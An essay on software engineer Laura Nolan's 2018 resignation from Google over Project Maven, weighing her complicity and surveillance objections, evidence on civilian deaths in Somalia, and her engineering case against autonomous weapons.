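# Laura Nolan's 2018 Resignation from Google over Project Maven

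## Project Maven and how Nolan came to leave Google

Laura Nolan is a software engineer from Dublin who resigned from Google in June 2018 over the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone video. Thousands of Google employees, including Nolan, signed a letter against the work, and some quit. Nolan went on to campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and use force against them without a specific human command. She worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations, and with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group that co-founded the campaign. Her job at Google was to keep the company's computer systems running, and she had never been a weapons or AI engineer. She began to object when she learned that Maven would need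 those systems.

### What Maven was for and what Google supplied

Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, started Maven in April 2017, when the military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. The programme's first task was to build computer-vision algorithms for analysts "encumbered by the sheer volume of full-motion video data", according to a Defense Department description quoted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Computer vision software learns to recognise things in pictures, so it can mark a vehicle or a person in a frame for an analyst to check. The Intercept (2018) reported that the military had 1,100 drones and wanted the analysis to aim its bombing of the Islamic State better.

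Google won its share of the work in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed. The details come from internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In the emails, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She also expected that, as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as the revenue Google hoped for, though she could equally have meant the Pentagon's total budget for the programme. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. She withdrew that figure in an internal note of 8 June 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused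 to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

The Intercept also obtained an internal timeline that describes some of the work by Google's engineers. On 27 October 2017, a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software and, from June 2018, test it. The core of the product was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". The engineers were also working on the user interface and considering harder uses that the customer had asked about.

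In public, Google described a smaller role. A spokesman told reporters in March 2018 that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. He said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only" (eWeek, *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images*). But engineers who visit an air base and refine a product with its users are doing more than providing free software. The "non-offensive" description is also doubtful, since some drones rely on this kind of analysis to identify human targets for missiles, as the Bend Bulletin pointed out in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018). Much else about the project is still unclear. A year after the first press reports, The Intercept (2019) was still asking what Maven's "38 classes of objects"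 were.

### The air gap

An air gap isolates computers from outside networks. Commercial cloud companies normally keep many customers' data on shared machines. With an air gap, Bloomberg explained, an agency gets its own hardware, physically separate from everyone else's. It knows where its data is and can wipe it. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, questioned whether this is useful security or mainly "psychological" comfort. But an air gap is required for military and intelligence cloud services, as GeekWire noted, so Google needed one to serve those customers.

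Google did not meet the requirement. In March 2018 it announced "Moderate" approval under FedRAMP, the federal government's standards for cloud services, which was enough for almost 80 per cent of government cloud contracts. Amazon and Microsoft had each set up a separate government cloud to get "High" certificates, which allowed them to hold more sensitive data.

Google would need to close that gap to compete for a much larger contract than Maven. On 12 September 2017 the Pentagon had announced the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Black's email tied Maven to a memo about moving the Defense Department to the cloud, which The Intercept took to be a reference to JEDI. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification because of Maven, and called this "priceless".

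### Nolan's job and the meeting in San Francisco

Nolan was a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep large computer systems running. Ben Treynor Sloss, a Google vice-president, defines the field in Google's *In Conversation* as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations function". In *Life of An SRE*, an episode of Google's own podcast, Nolan says she worked mainly on advertising systems, data pipelines and databases, and later on the edge of Google's network. By 2017 she was technical lead of a team in Dublin.

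Nolan says she worked at Google from 2013 to 2018. The conference biography USENIX's *Laura Nolan*, which dates from her time at the company, also gives 2013 as her starting year. The introduction to her interview with Mozilla (2022), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, mistakenly gives her time at Google as nine years.

Nolan gives her fullest account of how she learned about Maven in that same Mozilla interview, the podcast episode *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022). In late 2017 she was in San Francisco for a one-to-one meeting with a technical lead she always tried to see on her visits. He told her that her team would have to take part in a very big upcoming project to build air-gapped data centres, so that Google could process classified information. When Nolan asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive, he told her it was for Project Maven. She considers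 herself lucky to have had a straight answer, because he could have said it was for reliability.

In *Laura*, a profile for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, Nolan describes the request slightly differently, saying she was to help obtain a higher security certification for Google's cloud so that Maven could run in-house rather than on the Defense Department's machines. The two accounts are consistent, because the higher certification required separate hardware, among other things. They are also consistent with Google's statement about unclassified data if the pilot used unclassified video and the new data centres were for a later stage, though this explanation is an inference.

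Some press accounts describe her as much more directly involved in Maven than she does. Business Insider, citing the Guardian, described her as someone who had worked on the project and wrote that she "was recruited" to it, a passage that Slashdot's *Ex-Google Engineer Says That Robot Weapons May Cause Accidental Mass Killings* reproduces. Nolan herself describes an infrastructure team whose work was going to be needed, and her refusal to take part: "I could not work on this, no matter how indirectly". She does not describe building any part of Maven. Her account is more reliable because it is first-hand and she had little reason to play down her role, since a campaigner against military AI would gain authority from having worked on Maven.

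Sources also differ on the date of the discovery. The Irish Times' *Rise of the killer robots* puts it in early 2018, but Nolan says 2017 in both the Mozilla interview and the campaign profile. Most of her colleagues heard in early 2018, which may explain the error.

She then took her objections to "pretty much every senior person I could". She felt unable to discuss it with anyone outside Google, and colleagues told her that it couldn't be true. The company's leaders mostly presented the work as support for American troops. She recalls in the Mozilla podcast that others argued that Google's values were irrelevant and that a cloud platform should be neutral about what customers do with it. The scale of the surveillance troubled her. She says there was talk of an interface in which an analyst could click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions with other people.

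Nolan is the only source for much of this: the meeting, what the technical lead told her, her conversations with senior staff and the clickable house. The Sunday Business Post's *Google’s Dublin workers asked to work on US drone warfare project* reported that managers had asked an Irish engineer to help develop a system for keeping Defense Department data classified on Google's computers. Wall's *Ireland neutral on neutrality* makes clear that the engineer was Nolan, so the story is her own testimony rather than independent confirmation.

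There is stronger evidence for the setting. The leaked emails show that Google was pursuing the certification in September 2017, and that its sales staff connected it with Maven. Four current and former employees told Bloomberg about an air-gap project in the cloud division in early 2018, which a group of engineers had refused to build. Bloomberg called the feature "not technically very difficult", while Nolan remembers a huge undertaking, though she was talking about whole data centres and Bloomberg about a piece of software. This evidence shows that Google had reason to make the request she describes at the time, but it doesn't prove that the San Francisco conversation took place.

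### From the disclosure to the AI Principles

Word of Maven spread inside Google in late February 2018. An engineer named Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website. The public learned of it on 6 March, when the technology site Gizmodo published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018).

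The open letter followed, which Nolan credits to Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at the company who did much of the organising. Its signatories told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to pull out of Maven and to announce that the company would never "build warfare technology", as The Irish Times' *Google employees make stand against US drone programme* reported. Nolan signed the letter, according to her ICRAC biography, *Laura Nolan*.

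Published counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 on 4 April. The figure was nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and on 21 June Bloomberg reported over 4,000, or roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. Later accounts that say "more than 3,000" use the April figure.

Greene tried to calm staff at a meeting in April. According to attendees cited by Fortune (2018), she promised that Google would take on no more work like Maven until it had principles to govern such work, and apologized that it had signed the contract without any. Employees had begun to leave by then. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer, left in April and complained of poor communication about the contract. In mid-May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning and called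 these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Those leaving objected to AI in drone warfare, and many also felt that executives had stopped listening to them.

On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the Maven contract, which was for 18 months and would end in March 2019. She said "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Alba's source in *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*. A story on the science site phys.org, *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018), states that the contract runs to the end of 2019, which cannot be right for an 18-month deal dating from September 2017.

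Six days later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles, the rules for its AI work that Greene had promised. They ruled out AI for weapons. Google took that pledge off its public website in February 2025, Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

### When Nolan resigned, and what that rules out

Laura Nolan told Mozilla that the Principles were "the last straw". They allowed a broad range of surveillance projects, which convinced her that Google was willing to continue such work, and she thought she could speak about it more freely from outside. The Bend Bulletin's *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018), a syndicated New York Times report, says she left in June. Neither source gives the day. If she decided to resign after reading the Principles, she did so between 7 and 30 June, at least six days after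 Greene's announcement, so her resignation cannot have influenced the decision not to renew.

One piece of evidence points the other way: The Irish Times reported that Nolan had already resolved to work elsewhere by the time the protest forced Google to give up the contract. She may well have been thinking about leaving for months and found her final reason to go in the Principles. But her intention could have put pressure on executives only if they knew of it, and nothing shows that they did. There is also no sign that she was one of the dozen whose resignations became news in May.

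Her actions before 1 June may have had some effect. She had been objecting to senior people since late 2017 and had signed the letter, but nobody can separate her influence from that of about 4,000 others.

The employees had already won their main demand when Nolan left, so she was protesting what Google might do next. The obvious candidate was JEDI, the contract she believed executives really wanted.

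Google dropped out of that competition on 8 October 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unsure the contract would fit its AI Principles and disliked the Pentagon's plan to give all the work to one company. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports that Google also lacked the necessary classification clearances. By Nolan's account, her team's air-gapped data centres were supposed to help Google get clearance to handle classified data.

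The Maven contract ran until it expired in March 2019. Shortly before that, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. According to The Intercept (2019), that company would use Google's ordinary cloud computing for "some workloads", but none of its AI services. Maven would therefore still run partly on Google's servers after Google gave up the image recognition work.

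## Responsibility for work that supports a weapon at a distance

Nolan had refused to provide ordinary cloud computing support for a military programme. She would have had no direct part in the video recognition, but she told the Guardian in 2019, "I realised that I was still part of the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. She expected the work to lead the American military to kill more people in places like Afghanistan.

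Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Maven would help the US military find and kill more people.
2. Keeping Maven's systems running contributes to that killing.
3. Contributing to a serious wrong is itself wrong.
4. So she must not take part.

The conclusion follows only if the additional killing is a serious wrong, and someone who thinks the war against the Islamic State was just may deny that. Nolan told the Mozilla podcast that she thought running surveillance systems "geared towards finding people to kill" was "flat out wrong". A person doesn't have to be a pacifist to worry about such work, because an engineer who helps to run a general tool for finding targets can't choose which campaigns it serves. The Arms Control Association notes that American drones also operated outside formal war zones, in Yemen for example, under policies that critics found opaque.

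Nolan made a much broader claim to The New York Times in October 2018, in a report that the Bend Bulletin carried. She said it was her "personal feeling" that if Google was doing something she found "ethically unacceptable, then I was contributing to it". On this view, an engineer contributes to Maven just by working for Google.

### Three engineers

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. An accomplice must do something that contributes to the wrong, or at least could, and must know this or be in a position to know it. They need not want the wrong to happen. Their share of the blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they knew, how freely they acted, how central their contribution was and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

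Google's engineers had met the Air Force analysts who would use the software, so they knew what it was for. No single engineer was indispensable, because other companies were also training algorithms for Maven. But the whole purpose of the product was to recognise objects, so any engineer who built the recognition model made a central contribution.

Nolan would have been in the position of an engineer who runs the model's servers. The model can't recognise anything unless it is running, so that engineer makes a real contribution, and Nolan knew what the work was for because a technical lead had told her. Ling argues in *Accountability in Data Centric Warfare* that the weapons industry now includes computing companies and data brokers that few people used to count as part of it. How central the servers are depends on whether the military has others. By Nolan's account, the alternative was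 the Defense Department's own machines, so the department could probably have managed without her team, though perhaps less well. She would have been complicit, but less so than the engineer who built the model.

The last engineer maintains Colossus, a storage system that Google Search, Maps and Gmail all use. Suppose some of Maven's data were stored there too. This engineer would do the same work if Maven didn't exist, and couldn't withhold it from the Pentagon without also withholding it from everyone who uses Gmail. The engineer also wouldn't know about the connection unless somebody mentioned Maven. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the engineer deserves little or no blame.

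Nolan's broader claim applies equally to all three people despite these differences, because they all work for Google. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) might support her claim, since it holds people accountable for a collective wrong they intentionally join in, even if their own part makes no difference. But someone who maintains storage for Gmail intends to help run Gmail, and has not joined in analysing drone video. Another argument for the claim is that profits from Google's other products paid for its move into military work. By that reasoning, the businesses that buy its advertisements would also be complicit, and American taxpayers would be more complicit than either the advertisers or the employees, because they paid for Maven itself. Because this argument implicates nearly everyone, it is not much help in deciding who should quit.

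The broader claim explains why Nolan resigned, which the argument about servers does not. If running Maven's systems was wrong, she could have refused that project and moved to another team. To justify resigning, she had to believe either that staying at Google was itself a contribution or that more such work would come, and she believed both by the time she had read the AI Principles.

### What engineers know about their own work

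Lepora and Goodin's condition about knowledge is hard to apply in a large technology company. Nolan told The New York Times that most Google engineers would struggle to be sure that their work didn't contribute to military projects in some way. They build infrastructure that many products share, and other people decide its purpose.

Even a small company can keep its engineers from knowing what their work is for. Clarifai, an AI start-up in New York, also won a Maven contract, and in 2017 it put eight engineers and researchers to work on the project in a room with paper over the windows. Employees called the room "The Chamber of Secrets". Three people with knowledge of the project told The New York Times that even those working inside did not fully understand it. When staff asked, the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, described government work on "analytics" or "surveillance" that would "save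 lives". Staff learned of the Maven contract from documents on the company's internal systems. One engineer quit the project immediately after a meeting at which Defense Department officials talked frankly about killing.

Clarifai disputes this. Its spokesman said the company had briefed the team at the start, that everyone on it had agreed to the work, and that two people who declined had moved to other projects. The three critics were anonymous and the company had a reputation to protect, so it is hard to say who is right about the briefing.

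Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, had a similar problem with Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China. His research was on handling different languages in search, and he didn't think it was involved until he noticed Chinese on his project's list of languages. He asked Jeff Dean, Google's head of artificial intelligence, whether his work would contribute to censorship. By Poulson's account, Dean showed him a draft email saying Google would not give every employee full transparency, partly to protect customers' confidentiality. Poulson quit the next day.

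Secrecy of this kind moves much of the blame from engineers to the managers who know what the work is for. Engineers who have grounds for suspicion still bear some of it, since they can ask, as Poulson did, but asking only helps if someone is willing to answer. Nolan concluded that individual conscience was too weak a safeguard and told Mozilla that she wanted "more alarms, explicit rules, and laws".

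### The separate case against surveillance

Nolan also objected to Maven as mass surveillance, and this objection would stand even if the software never led to a strike. She described a system that would track every person in an area in near real time and record which buildings they entered and who visited them at home. The clickable house was part of this system. She found such tracking especially intrusive in places with no active war.

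Other evidence supports part of her description. Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google Earth-like AI surveillance tool* says that Google managers' emails, obtained by Gizmodo, describe a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building and "see everything associated with it". The tool would also monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, heard a similar description from the military side. She said in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the programme, wanted Google to make "a kind of Google Earth for war". However, the emails record a pitch, and the evidence for the timeline of a household's interactions is still Nolan's own account.

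The plan to watch whole populations was public. In 2018, academics who opposed the project wrote in the Guardian that Maven would eventually process footage from cameras "that can view entire towns" (passage reproduced by Stanford CIS).

To show the harm, Nolan cites *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people were afraid to send their children to school or go to funerals. But the drones there carried missiles, and people feared an attack as well as being watched. The report is better evidence against armed drones than against surveillance alone.

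An engineer also contributes more directly to surveillance than to a strike. A strike kills someone only after a commander decides to attack, but if recording everyone's movements is wrong in itself, whoever keeps the servers running is helping to do it all day. Defenders can reply that armies have always watched their enemies, which is a good defense of surveillance on a battlefield but a weak one when the people being watched live in a town at peace.

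### What the AI Principles ruled out

In its Principles of June 2018, Google said it would not design or deploy several kinds of AI, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* reported that the company would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

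Nolan thought the weapons clause did not cover the work that Google wanted. She told Mozilla that a weapon is only "the tip of the spear", with a great deal of surveillance and analysis behind it. The words "principal purpose" support her reading, because software that finds vehicles in video has many uses, and a company could say that injury was not the main one. But "directly facilitate injury" might well cover software that picks out a target for a missile, and Google itself would have had to interpret the clause.

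She also complained that the accepted norms the surveillance clause relied on did not exist. In practice, she said, they were whatever the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wanted to do. This is slightly overstated, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, and another of the Principles ruled out technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". But the United States has long denied that the covenant binds it outside its own territory, so the covenant gives little protection to households that American drones watch abroad.

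C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) read the clause as stricter than Nolan did. It judged that the clause probably ruled out the long-term surveillance behind targeted killings in Afghanistan, but might allow the same technology over Iraq in the fight against the Islamic State. The article also pointed out that Google had built its Maven software on TensorFlow, which is open source, and that this made it harder to build in limits on use. Once the Pentagon had an algorithm it could train, it could go on developing it without Google. A supplier can't easily enforce a rule about uses after delivery, and this seems a more serious weakness than the vagueness Nolan complained of.

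### The case for doing the work

Google's leaders said that Maven would support American troops, and at least one example shows how it could save a soldier's life. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen, as Manson recounts in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026).

The same ability can also lead forces to kill the wrong people. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State's leader near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

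Supporters also expect better software to spare civilians. In 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes this alongside a Google engineer's reply to such claims: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." The military had watched the driver in Kabul for hours and misread what he was doing, an error that software for labelling people and vehicles might not have corrected.

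Elected governments also decide when to fight, and many people would rather leave military policy to them than to a technology company's staff. According to Inside Story, Cukor insisted that humans make the final decisions about targets and that the laws of war apply. These are good reasons for an engineer not to sabotage a military project, but they don't oblige anyone to work on it. Nolan's team was also in Dublin, outside the electorate that controls the Pentagon. A commander's final decision doesn't free the engineer of complicity, because an accomplice by definition helps with something another person decides to do. Maven's secrecy further weakens the argument from democratic control, because its budget is classified and, as Kraus notes, it has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

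Nolan heard the argument inside Google that a cloud platform is neutral. That is a reasonable defence of an engineer who maintains shared storage on the same terms for everyone, but it is much weaker for air-gapped data centres that Google would have built partly for Maven.

The hardest objection for Nolan to answer is that someone else would do the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the user interface that Cukor had wanted from Google, and Microsoft and Amazon were also willing to work on Maven. If all that matters is how many people Maven kills, her refusal may have achieved nothing. But complicity concerns what a person does, and a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver available. Defenders of Maven who raise this objection also can't consistently claim that Google's resistance delayed the programme enough to lead to ten deaths in Kabul, since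 that would mean the company wasn't so easy to replace.

### Whether Maven led to more deaths

Nolan's argument starts from her prediction that Maven would help the military kill more people. Cukor expected the software to let analysts process two or three times as much data in the same time, according to C4ISRNET. They could probably find more targets as a result, but that does not establish whether more people died.

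The most direct attempt to find out is a November 2026 study of Somalia by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Airwars's records combine military statements, news reports, social media and internal documents, according to The Intercept (2020). The table uses the results in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version in The Intercept, and adds deaths per strike calculated from those results.

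| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the added strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 came from a higher death toll per strike.

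The study can't show that Maven caused either change. It has no comparison group, and the rules for the air campaign changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*. A change in data collection could also have affected the count. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 data, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, and the switch to another group's methods falls inside the later period.

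To separate Maven's effect from the rest, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and the military keeps that secret or doesn't know. Airwars and The Independent asked about an American strike that killed a student in Iraq in 2024. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes that had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

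Manson's findings about Somalia make a large early effect unlikely. The first algorithms flickered on and off and marked everything in view, and operators soon disconnected them. Operators later resumed using the software with a contractor's help, but its detections were still wrong more than half the time. Maven was therefore in Somalia but unused for an unknown part of the "after" period. The study found no evidence that AI reduced harm, but with these data it was unlikely to detect a modest effect in either direction.

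The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the company joined only after Google decided to leave and was not involved in the first deployment.

Google's software was also probably not involved in Somalia at the start, although it could have been later. Several contractors trained Maven's algorithms, and Kraus does not say whose ran there. The leaked timeline had Air Force analysts testing Google's product only from June 2018, six months after Maven reached Baledogle.

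Afghanistan is a clearer case. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work there until the contract ended in 2019, and that the military continued to use them while another company maintained them. That stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought the company and ended its work on Maven. Nolan was right that Google's software would be used in the war in Afghanistan, but it remains unknown how many strikes it assisted and whether it raised the number of deaths.

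## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Google's software for Maven marked objects in drone video and left people to decide what to do about them. Since leaving the company, Nolan has campaigned against weapons that would make that decision too. In a 2019 Guardian interview, she predicted that such weapons would endanger humanity far more than remotely piloted drones.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

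An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets by itself, whereas the crew of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, chooses the target and fires. Maven's software analyzes video and is not a weapon, and the Guardian noted that nothing suggested Google was developing autonomous weapons. But an air force could let similar recognition software fire a drone's weapons, a conversion Nolan called "just a software problem these days".

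Missile defence is harder to classify. Some systems have an automatic mode in which they detect an incoming missile and fire at it before an operator could approve the shot. Nolan told the Guardian that she would not ban missile defences, since they are "under full human control". That overstates the control operators have in automatic mode. A better reason to exempt these systems is that they fire at missiles, in a small area, while people watch and can switch them off.

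In September 2026, government experts agreed on a definition that may exempt many of these systems. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can, without intervention by an operator, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A system that can only hit missiles seems to fall outside it.

The same definition could cover software like Maven's. An earlier draft by the same expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, while the final version only requires the parts to be "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a sensor or a data-processing system might now count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can supply one with targets. The chair of the talks said the new wording meant the same as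 the old. If Sari is right, the law could come to treat some supporting systems as part of the kill chain, much as Nolan treated Maven's servers.

Campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over any use of force, but governments disagree about what that requires. It could mean that a person approves every attack, or that a person decides beforehand where, when and against what the weapon may be free to attack. The 2026 draft text relied mainly on limits set beforehand. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for:

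- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is legal
- restrictions on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon

A weapon could meet all these conditions and still kill a particular person without anyone having approved that attack.

### Nolan's work for the campaign

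Nolan spoke to The New York Times about Maven in October 2018 and had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by the end of that year. She told the podcast Screaming in the Cloud in 2023 that she learned of the campaign after leaving Google. Most of its members were lawyers, disarmament experts and philosophers, and only a few were technologists. She had spent years running large computer systems, and letting such a system choose targets over an unreliable network, with teenagers operating the system, seemed "outrageous" to her.

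Nolan gave her first on-camera interview after leaving Google to the BBC's Politics Live, according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence*. By September 2019 she had also briefed UN diplomats in New York and Geneva, the Guardian reported, though it gave no dates and few details. No text of a statement by her seems to be public, so it would be wrong to call these briefings testimony.

ICRAC's website lists several statements to the UN under Nolan's name, but she may only have uploaded them. In one, from May 2025, the speaker introduces himself as Matthew Breay Bolton, another ICRAC member. Two others, from 2024 and 2025, are submissions by ICRAC as a whole.

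### The engineering case

Nolan's essay *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, from around 2019, begins with the difficulty of testing software. A program's state is everything it is keeping track of at a given moment, and each additional variable multiplies the number of possible states. A program with just 40 yes-or-no variables has 2<sup>40</sup> possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing 1,000 of them a second would take some 35 years. Engineers usually test a program just after starting it, when its state is predictable, so they learn less about how it will behave after hours in the field.

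But engineers can check a program without testing every state. They can group states that the program handles in the same way and test a few from each group, or they can prove that a property holds in all of them. Burch and colleagues showed in *Symbolic Model Checking* (1990) how to check designs with more than 10<sup>20</sup> states. Passengers also trust their lives to flight-control software that nobody has tested exhaustively. Nolan accepts that methods exist for building safety-critical software, but she says research on applying them to autonomous systems is in its infancy. The number of states is therefore a reason for very careful engineering, but it does not show that a safe autonomous weapon is impossible.

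A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and here Nolan has a much stronger argument. She imagines a weapon encountering armed men who look like insurgents but are hunting for food, and asks how it would distinguish an 18-year-old combatant from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits. The two may look identical on video. They differ in why they are carrying guns, and no one knows how to write a rule that reliably infers this from an image. If the rule mistakes the hunters for combatants, a program that follows it perfectly will kill them.

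People make this mistake too, as did the crew that watched an innocent driver in Kabul for hours. A person can ask someone who knows the area, or notice that something about the scene doesn't fit, but we can't tell from the example how often people would do so.

Systems that use machine learning may also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. Nolan mentions unexpected radar signals and weather that the programmers had not considered. Enemies will also create such conditions deliberately. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which a robot that had learned to detect people from footage of them walking failed to detect any of the eight US marines who tried to approach it. Two of the marines somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

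Nolan told the Guardian that the only real way to test autonomous weapons was in combat. That claim goes too far, because the marines exposed a serious flaw without any combat. But an enemy with months to study a weapon will probably find tricks that the testers missed.

Her claim that people can fool computer vision still holds in 2026. Recognition has become far more accurate since 2019, but researchers have found no general defence against images and objects designed to mislead it.

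Attackers could also hack the weapon itself. Nolan writes that nobody has ever built a computer system that can't be hacked, and that people have hacked even air-gapped ones. With no pilot in control, an attacker might change an autonomous weapon's behaviour without anyone noticing at first. But a remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or try to take over. An autonomous weapon can work without one, which is one reason the war in Ukraine has increased demand for autonomy. It is not obvious which kind is more secure overall.

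Nolan cites automation bias as an objection to the natural remedy for all these faults, which is to have a person approve each attack. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over their own judgement or other evidence. Her example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Investigators cited operators' overconfidence in it as a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. In March 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew's control over the decision to fire was hardly meaningful. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

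A computer that explained its suggestions might help operators catch its errors. Nolan wrote that modern AI could give no reasons that people could understand, and that research on explainable AI had made no real progress. This is out of date, because many current models write out their reasoning in plain language and researchers can trace some of what happens inside a neural network. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make automation bias worse.

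Nolan later began a master's degree in human factors at Lund University. On the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, she distinguished two kinds of automation. A "prosthesis" does the whole job and hides the details from its user, while an "amplifier" lets people do more and still see what is going on. She was discussing cloud software, but the distinction is also useful for weapons. An operator who sees only a box around a target and a button to approve it has little basis for refusing.

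Nolan told the Guardian that the likelihood of a disaster is proportional to how many autonomous weapons are in an area. Her point is clearer when applied to the size of a disaster. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly opening fire on a given day. On average one will do so, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. Now suppose that 1,000 machines share a fault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being triggered on any given day. The average is still one wrongful attack a day, but almost every day passes without one, and all 1,000 machines attack when the fault is triggered. Nolan fears that an accident on this scale could start a "flash war" before anyone could stop it.

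### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons say they would be more accurate and so kill fewer civilians. Nolan answers with a distinction from the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's *A Theory of the Drone*, where accuracy can mean three things:

- **Hitting what you aim at.** Nolan says laser guidance solved this long ago.
- **Limiting the blast.** This depends on the size of the explosive, and she says autonomy can't help with it.
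- **Choosing the right target.** Autonomy might conceivably help here, but she sees no good reason to expect it, because military handbooks describe targeting as full of grey areas and judgement.

Her point about the blast is too hasty, since a weapon that can recognise and follow a target at close range may need less explosive. But her main point is right. Accurately hitting the wrong person spares nobody, so the supporters' case depends on better target selection. In *Killer Robots Considered Harmful*, Nolan (2022) adds that highly automated systems have a poor record in complex, high-stakes situations. Airliners are an obvious counterexample, though people rarely try to deceive autopilots.

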